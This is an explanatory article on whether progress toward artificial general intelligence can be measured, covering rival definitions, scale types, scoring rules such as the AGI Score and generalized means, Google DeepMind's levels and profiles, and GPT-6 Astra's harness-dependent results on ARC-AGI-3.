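# Whether progress toward artificial general intelligence can be measured, and why its milestones are often vague

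## What AGI milestones are and what depends on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Several developers say AGI is their goal, including OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. Developers often describe their progress in milestones, which are named points on the way to AGI that a company has either reached or not. But researchers, companies and governments have never agreed on a definition of AGI, so it is often unclear what a developer has achieved when it announces that it has reached a milestone.

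OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast of 1 September 2026, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. Two days later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, presented a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

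### Competing definitions

The goal of AGI is older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, "grease a car" and "play office politics". The term "AGI" became popular around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, and added that definitions of AGI then narrowed too. Robots kept failing at tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, so the common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

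OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, dropped both work and autonomy and wrote of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that each wording has its own problem. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the standard can change even if the technology doesn't. "Smarter" doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools.

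Other definitions are based on human cognitive ability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The paper divides this into ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence, including reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. It leaves out physical skill and how much the system could earn. OpenAI and Microsoft, however, have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that definition because the iPhone also generates billions without being generally intelligent.

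A hypothetical case shows how much these wordings differ. Suppose a company makes $5 billion a year from an AI system for office work. The system drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software, runs for days without supervision, and does most computer-based jobs better than the people who hold them now. But it retains nothing from one assignment to the next, so a customer who corrects it on Monday has to correct it again on Tuesday or supply written notes.

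| Definition | Is the office system AGI? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Yes, if only work at a computer counts | Whether nursing, building and driving are part of "work" |
| Generally smarter than humans (Altman) | No clear answer | Which humans, at which tasks |
| Matches a well-educated adult across cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It cannot store new long-term memories |
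| Generates $100 billion in profit (reported of OpenAI and Microsoft) | No | Prices and competition |

The system might become AGI by the profit definition, without any change to its code, if the company's only serious competitor went bankrupt and the company raised its prices twentyfold. If engineers instead gave the system a good memory and fixed its other cognitive gaps, it would meet the cognitive definition. But nobody would buy it if running it now cost more than the salaries it was meant to save. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

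The same thing happens with actual claims. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined a common recent argument that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument succeeded only if AGI required nothing more than performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under definitions based on the full range of human abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definition gave no verdict because there wasn't enough evidence that AI was replacing labor broadly. Aguilera Briones alone picked the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Models have also improved considerably since then, and some of the verdicts may have changed, but the definitions would still not be equivalent if they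 had.

Some researchers object to comparing machines with people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not meaningfully general, so a system built to match it would not be general either. The paper favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI has existed for years. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, the text-predicting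 systems behind today's chatbots, were barely articulate but could be given an open-ended range of requests.

### Vague, ambiguous and unverifiable

Critics usually call AGI "vague" and stop there. The complaint runs together three faults that have different causes and need different repairs.

A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not, but no particular millimeter separates them, and measuring a borderline person more exactly does not settle whether that person is tall. "Generally smarter than humans" is vague in the same way. If AI improves by degrees, there may be years in which a well-informed person could reasonably say either that it meets this description or that it does not. Altman has made roughly this point. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* he called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence",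 and in a 2024 interview he doubted that he and his interviewer would agree even on the year it arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman from the Astra briefing also describing AGI as vague, a "gray, fuzzy thing".

A cut-off makes a vague milestone precise. For example, legislators set the age of majority at eighteen because courts need a clear threshold and age is easy to check, even though people don't change overnight on that birthday. A cut-off for AGI would be arbitrary in the same way, but could still be useful.

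An ambiguous term, such as "bank", has several meanings, each of which may be precise. AGI is ambiguous between the economic and cognitive definitions, among others, and the definitions themselves contain further ambiguities. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and a system could meet one of these standards and fail another. If two people agree about everything a model does but still disagree about whether it is AGI, that is a good sign that the term is ambiguous. Aguilera Briones sees this pattern in the 2023 dispute that arose when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. Critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. More testing would not have settled that dispute, because resolving an ambiguity requires speakers to say which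 meaning they intend.

Ambiguity can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. A speaker can prove the weaker version (the model beats educated adults on these tasks) while listeners accept the stronger one (the model has the abilities of an educated adult). Listeners can be misled this way even if the speaker doesn't intend it.

Unverifiability is a different problem from vagueness, because outsiders may be unable to check even a precise claim. Suppose a developer announces that an unreleased model completes 80 percent of 500 engineering tasks, which the company wrote and keeps secret. An engineer at the company could quickly look up whether this is true, but outsiders can't. Better definitions wouldn't help them. They need access to the model, the tasks or the records, or a report from someone independent who has had that access.

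Fixing one problem with a milestone can leave another in place. A profit threshold is neither vague nor ambiguous once accountants have settled the rules, but outsiders cannot check it while the company's books are closed. Even if a developer opened its laboratory to inspectors, they could not confirm that a model is "generally smarter than humans" without criteria for judging it.

### Benchmarks, milestones and internal classifications

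Claims about progress toward AGI come in several forms, and the three faults do not affect them equally.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens benchmarks to student exams. The ARC-AGI benchmark, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, shows a model a few examples of colored squares on a grid and asks it to complete a new grid in the same pattern. The test produces a numerical score, and others can rerun it if they have access to the tasks or the model. But a high score doesn't necessarily show general intelligence. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News. When a model called Astra did well on a later version of the test, the foundation that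 runs it cited "meaningful progress" but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

A benchmark score becomes a milestone when someone sets a threshold in advance and states what reaching it will mean. Most milestones in public discussion are not defined this way. People speak of reaching "human-level AI," for example, but the phrase specifies neither a test nor who has the authority to decide that a model has passed.

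An internal classification is a set of levels that a developer defines and uses to rate its own models. The developer need not publish the definitions, the tests or the results. In July 2024, OpenAI executives reportedly told employees that the company was at the first of its levels and close to the next. Fortune (2024) wrote that "we have no way of knowing" how close to AGI that put OpenAI. Google DeepMind researchers had published their own set of levels the year before, which allowed outsiders to dispute it, but they had not fixed the tasks that would place a model at a given level.

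### Who relies on milestones

Much now depends on how AGI is defined. Under the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, certain commercial rights lasted until AGI arrived. The parties to such a contract must be able to determine whether AGI has arrived by a particular date, and they cannot do that if the term is vague.

In its Charter, OpenAI also attached a duty to the term, promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. To apply the promise, someone would have to estimate the odds of an event that nobody has defined precisely and judge whether the competitor was safety-conscious. An outsider would probably be unable to show that OpenAI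 had broken it. When Altman published new principles in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question".

Investors treat milestones as news about future returns. At the January 2025 announcement of Stargate, a large investment in AI infrastructure, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales accepts Altman's description of AGI as an irrelevant marketing term, but told Information Age that the term still matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

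Regulators have more trouble with a term that has several meanings than with one that has a single meaning and a vague boundary, because they can always set a cutoff once they know what the term refers to. Some government strategies already mention AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that the choice of definition could alter how officials apply them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks it is "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits all the definitions. Aguilera Briones stresses that countries without a leading developer face a further difficulty because they tend to regulate by thresholds that foreign companies and standards bodies wrote and can revise.

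Forecasters need an event that a third party could recognize, because otherwise nobody can score their predictions. The public has to decide how seriously to take claims about AGI, usually from headlines. Recht describes people trying to make sense of a mixture of marketing, science fiction and actual science.

Three questions remain: whether anyone can measure progress toward AGI, who benefits when a milestone stays vague, and what an outsider can check. On the second, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They may be right, but more ordinary causes could produce much the same pattern. Gradual improvement has no natural boundary, people have given the term different meanings over decades to suit different purposes, and companies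 have ordinary commercial and security reasons to keep unreleased models secret. Aguilera Briones records the material interests behind each definition but declines to infer a motive from a benefit. Evidence of deliberate vagueness would have to be something these innocent explanations do not predict, such as a developer withholding a precise definition or changing its wording when a payment comes to depend on it.

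## Whether a concept like AGI can be put on a scale

Developers sometimes put a number on their progress, for example by saying they are 80 percent of the way to AGI. The type of scale used determines whether such a number means anything.

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distances between them. The runner who finishes second in a race, for example, may have lost by a tenth of a second or by ten minutes. Numbered stages such as OpenAI's five internal levels are also ordinal, unless someone shows that the steps between them are equal. A company at level four therefore can't conclude that it has covered 80 percent of the distance to level five.

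An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. On the Celsius scale, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

A claim that AI is "80 percent of the way" to AGI requires at least an interval scale, plus an agreed start and finish. Water that started at 20°C and has reached 84°C is 80 percent of the way to boiling, and the answer is the same in Fahrenheit. If the start is the freezing point instead, the same water is 84 percent of the way. The stronger claim that a model has 80 percent of human general intelligence would require a ratio scale, on which zero means no intelligence at all. Neither claim could be used to predict how long the rest will take, because the last part may be the hardest.

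The research organization Epoch AI publishes something closer to an interval scale, a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. If the statistical assumptions behind the index hold, a three-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. But nobody has established where AGI lies on the index, so readers can calculate how much models have improved but not what fraction of the distance to AGI that improvement covers.

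### Construct validity in people and machines

A scale with equal steps is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. A mathematics exam in a language the student barely reads has low construct validity because it largely tests reading.

Psychologists who test people have a great advantage here because human abilities correlate. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) explains that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. *AI Evaluation* (2014) cites psychologists who treat general intelligence as a trait that extends to all cognitive tasks. A psychologist can therefore test somebody for an hour or two and infer a good deal about abilities that the test left out, much as an employer hiring an accountant assumes that the applicant can remember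 what a client said the day before.

That inference is unsafe for AI models. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, it got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Scores do correlate across AI models, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that links many capabilities to the amount of computing power used in training. But this mostly shows that larger models do better at the things researchers test. It doesn't show that a model's strength in one ability predicts its strength in others, as it does in people, and correlations among existing tests can't reveal a weakness that none of the tests covers.

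AI models can also answer test questions in ways that a person in an examination room can't. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures searching instead if the system can use the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about chess in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). Language models at the time were mediocre players at best, but a model with the right tools could download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level.

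Whether this is cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants a strong chess move has no reason to care where it came from, but a researcher learns almost nothing from it about how well the model plans. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind favor testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from its harness, the software around it. They would give the human participants the same tools. They admit that testing the whole system makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

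Prior exposure to test material is another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test, and advise evaluators to rephrase the questions. People can also cram for tests, but they study far less material than a model's training data, which can include most of the public internet.

### Levels based on human percentiles

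The best-known scale for AGI comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it does at that level, and it has only two values, narrow and general.

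| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online workers doing tasks by hand |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
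| 4: Exceptional (earlier "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes with the task. For writing English, the group is people who are literate and fluent in English. For a surgical diagnosis, it would presumably be surgeons, so the "50th percentile" would be a far more demanding standard there than in simple arithmetic.

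The levels form an ordinal scale. If an ability follows a bell curve, going from the 50th to the 90th percentile takes 1.28 standard deviations, and going from the 90th to the 99th takes 1.04. The final step, from the 99th percentile to beyond the best person alive, has no fixed size. Percentiles also depend on how closely people are bunched, so the same improvement can move a model past half the population in the middle of the curve and past almost nobody at the ends.

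A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on "most cognitive tasks", but Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks. They ask which tasks should count, what share a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They leave the benchmark for later because they think developing it is complex and needs many disciplines and organizations. They also doubt that tests designed for people would measure what they are meant to measure when given to machines.

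The office system that drafts contracts and keeps accounts better than most professionals but forgets every correction could be an Expert AGI if learning is one optional task among hundreds. If learning is compulsory, the system isn't general at any level. The percentiles are precise, but "AGI" is still vague because "most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify whether learning is required.

The two-valued scale for generality is also coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five grades of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Aguilera Briones objects that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of systems and any later revision remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems that would be rated.

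### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues supplied the list of tasks and the scoring rule that the levels lacked. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together.

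The definition takes ten broad abilities, gives each 10 percent of the total, and divides each into narrower ones. Of the ten points for reasoning, for example, four are for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and one is for adapting to a rule that nobody has stated. The points add up to an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100 percent, and a score of 100 percent counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
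|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Using the total scores to predict when a model will reach 100 assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that rate would reach 100 in early 2029. But a third of the increase came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero, while the score for memory storage, which is worth ten points, didn't change. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't make this projection and said only that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year.

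The 57 percent figure is also old. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several stronger models had come out. Epoch AI's index shows continued improvement over that period, but nobody can convert its points into percentages of AGI.

The total depends on several choices that the theory doesn't settle, including which abilities to count. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the AGI definition excludes six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory for a measure of generality but assigns half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50 percent.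 Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their list of cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

It is also uncertain what score should count as AGI. The verbal definition refers to a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than a college degree implies. If a typical graduate would score 80, a model that scored 80 would meet the verbal definition but appear to be 20 points short. Burnell and colleagues object that existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

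Finally, people assign the score by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and invite others to grade the models and publish their own estimates. This makes the test harder to train for, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

Even if everyone agreed on which abilities to measure and on a model's score in each, they would still need a rule for combining the scores. A system that scores 95, 90, 85 and 10 out of 100 on four abilities has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) of about 52, and a minimum of 10. Depending on the rule, the same system is more than two-thirds of the way to 100, about halfway, or a tenth of the way.

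The choice of rule can also change which of two systems ranks higher. A second system that scores 65 on all four abilities scores lower than the first by the arithmetic mean, 65 to 70, but much higher by the other two rules. If two companies had built these systems, each could correctly claim to be ahead by choosing a different rule.

The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The arithmetic mean lets 30 extra points in mathematics cancel 30 missing points in memory. The minimum allows no compensation. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similarly strict rule, in which a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities. Its drawback, as Fourati notes, is that only an improvement in the weakest ability changes the result.

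Fourati proposes using the generalized mean instead of choosing one rule. It is calculated by raising each score to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root.

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, when p = −1. Fourati averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. The system with scores of 95, 90, 85 and 10 would get about 51.

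With the ability scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, this method puts GPT-4 at 7 percent and GPT-5 at 24 percent. (Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 percent, one point above the figure in the table.) Fourati argues for the stricter measure on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. In people, reasoning needs working memory, and extreme imbalance between abilities usually goes with impairment. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system that scored 90 percent but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

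But the 24 percent depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. A floor of 1 percent would give about 39 percent. The underlying problem is that a geometric mean needs a scale with a true zero, and a zero on this test means that the model failed the chosen tasks, not that it has no memory. A few easier questions might have given it 2 or 3 percent and changed the result greatly.

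The score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided, because more subdivisions mean more chances of a zero. When Fourati applied the weighted geometric mean to the parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability fell from 70 percent to 19 percent because the model scored zero on one small part.

Fourati supports the new measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. GPT-5's 24 percent on the new measure was close to the roughly 18 percent that its Pro version then scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because the two percentages have no common unit, and with a harder or easier set of puzzles they would no longer have been close.

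The right rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the work at hand. A model with a poor memory but a very large context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once, can reread its notes every time. This works for translating a report, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it is inefficient and fails for projects that build up weeks of context. Researchers could test whether such substitutions work in particular jobs. The answer would probably differ between jobs, which is a reason to expect no single correct rule.

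### Profiles instead of totals

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues replace the single score with a profile of ten scores, one for each faculty. The faculties are: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning, plus two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each score.

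The human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group differs from both the skilled adults of the 2023 levels and the well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues, so a model could score above the median for one reference group and below it for another.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness, one above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone. The second standard is more demanding than it sounds, because if the faculties were independent, only about one adult in a thousand would meet it. Even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven. Most people are below average in at least one faculty, so a machine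 that met this standard would be more evenly capable than the typical person.

The framework is still largely a plan. Its profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to build tests for the framework.

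### The case against AGI as a milestone

Some critics think AGI would not be a real milestone even with better tests. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and the weapon had immediate effects. They argue that AGI has neither property, because no particular level of capability has special significance and new technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

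Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world more than the system. For example, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run experiments on people. Definitions based on internal processes, such as real understanding, are hard to check because nobody can observe those processes well. Definitions based on behavior rely on benchmarks, which developers can optimize for without making anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a declaration of AGI is not "actionable", meaning that it gives businesses and policymakers no reason to do anything differently.

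The argument about slow adoption concerns AI's effects and leaves open whether researchers can measure its abilities. People can also make a declaration of AGI actionable, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they tied commercial rights to its arrival. But Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that no natural threshold exists. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, has doubted that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven.

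In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues identify eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with unfamiliar data. They argue that vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. They also think that intelligence, like health and well-being, involves a judgment about which abilities are desirable. On this view, giving speed a tenth of an AGI score and manual dexterity nothing is partly a value judgment, even if it looks technical.

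Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better. They don't rule out that this could help, but they reject it mainly because they want the field to pursue many specific goals and because the word "intelligence" attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. Those may be good reasons not to organize a field around AGI, but they don't show that AGI is impossible to measure.

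### Measurement by convention

Poverty is at least as vague and value-laden as AGI, and governments routinely measure it. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, while the European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of their country's median. A person in Luxembourg can be below the EU's line and far above the World Bank's. Neither line marks a natural boundary, but governments can use either one to track whether poverty is rising or falling.

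The choice of mean also came up with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 its designers switched from an arithmetic mean to a geometric one so that a good result in one area could no longer fully offset a bad result in another. The switch changed some countries' ranks, but the index remained in use because its formula was public and anyone could recalculate it.

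AGI could have conventions of this kind, and the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues is already one. But unlike households, which don't choose the poverty line or practice for the survey, AI developers write some of the tests and can train models on others. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions and independent auditors. People also trust health measures because they predict important outcomes, as high blood pressure predicts strokes. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet established how a weakness in each of the faculties they list affects real work. Until researchers establish this, an AGI score will be less informative than a blood pressure reading.

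Some progress can be measured without an agreed single number. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven. Any rule that never lowers the total when an ability improves will therefore rank GPT-5 at least level with GPT-4, whatever the weights. People who disagree about the definition of AGI can accept this as progress. They need an agreed rule only when one model is better at some abilities and worse at others, or when they want to measure how far away AGI is.

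Many practical decisions do not require a settled definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several more specific systems that might arrive before or after it, such as an AI that can create a pandemic pathogen or one that can carry out AI research without people. Narayanan and Kapoor see no use in declaring AGI, but they want early warning of AI systems that can improve themselves. For that, a government would need a test of this ability and a threshold for it.

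## What tests of AI models show about progress

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a player works out unfamiliar games. It succeeded about 21 percent of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. Both tests compare the model with people, but whether someone thought AGI had arrived or was still some way off might depend on which result they saw.

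Single benchmarks like these are the most familiar evidence of progress. Researchers also estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, and build capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation that François Chollet co-founded to run his puzzle benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to experiment, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

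The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who met the game for the first time. For each level the rule is:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If people needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25 percent for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1 percent, so trying everything until something works earns almost nothing. The foundation gives a small, capped bonus to a model that beats the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent.

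At launch the best model on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, while the foundation reported that humans could solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. The 100 percent figure therefore means that some people solved each game, though a typical person might not have solved them all. The human action count for a level also comes from roughly the middle performer among those who completed it, so it excludes everyone who failed. An adult picked at random would probably score below 100 percent, which matters mainly when models score close to 100 and people start to speak of "human level".

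The ARC Prize Foundation had called ARC-AGI-3 the only unsaturated benchmark of its kind, meaning that top scores still left room to tell models apart. Within six months, in September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated it.

### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness passes along the notes a model writes for itself, but not the rest of its reasoning. The second harness, called a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

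| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | Not reported by ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard harness come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The higher figures come from ARC Prize's results page. Anthropic's model leads in one column and OpenAI's in the other.

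ARC Prize originally refused, with good reason, to report results from special harnesses on its official leaderboard. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. Much of the gain evidently came from human insight into particular games.

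OpenAI made a different complaint in the summer of 2026, objecting that ARC Prize's official setup switched off general features that its customers use. OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled its scores, and argued that commercial developers routinely fit the harness to each model. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent officially because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair, but it now publishes both kinds of score.

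Neither column shows the model's "real" ability. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it tests every model under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably closer to the human test, since the people in ARC Prize's testing center remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Buyers will also get the model with its memory features on. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed, while with the adapter it never scored below 96.7 percent.

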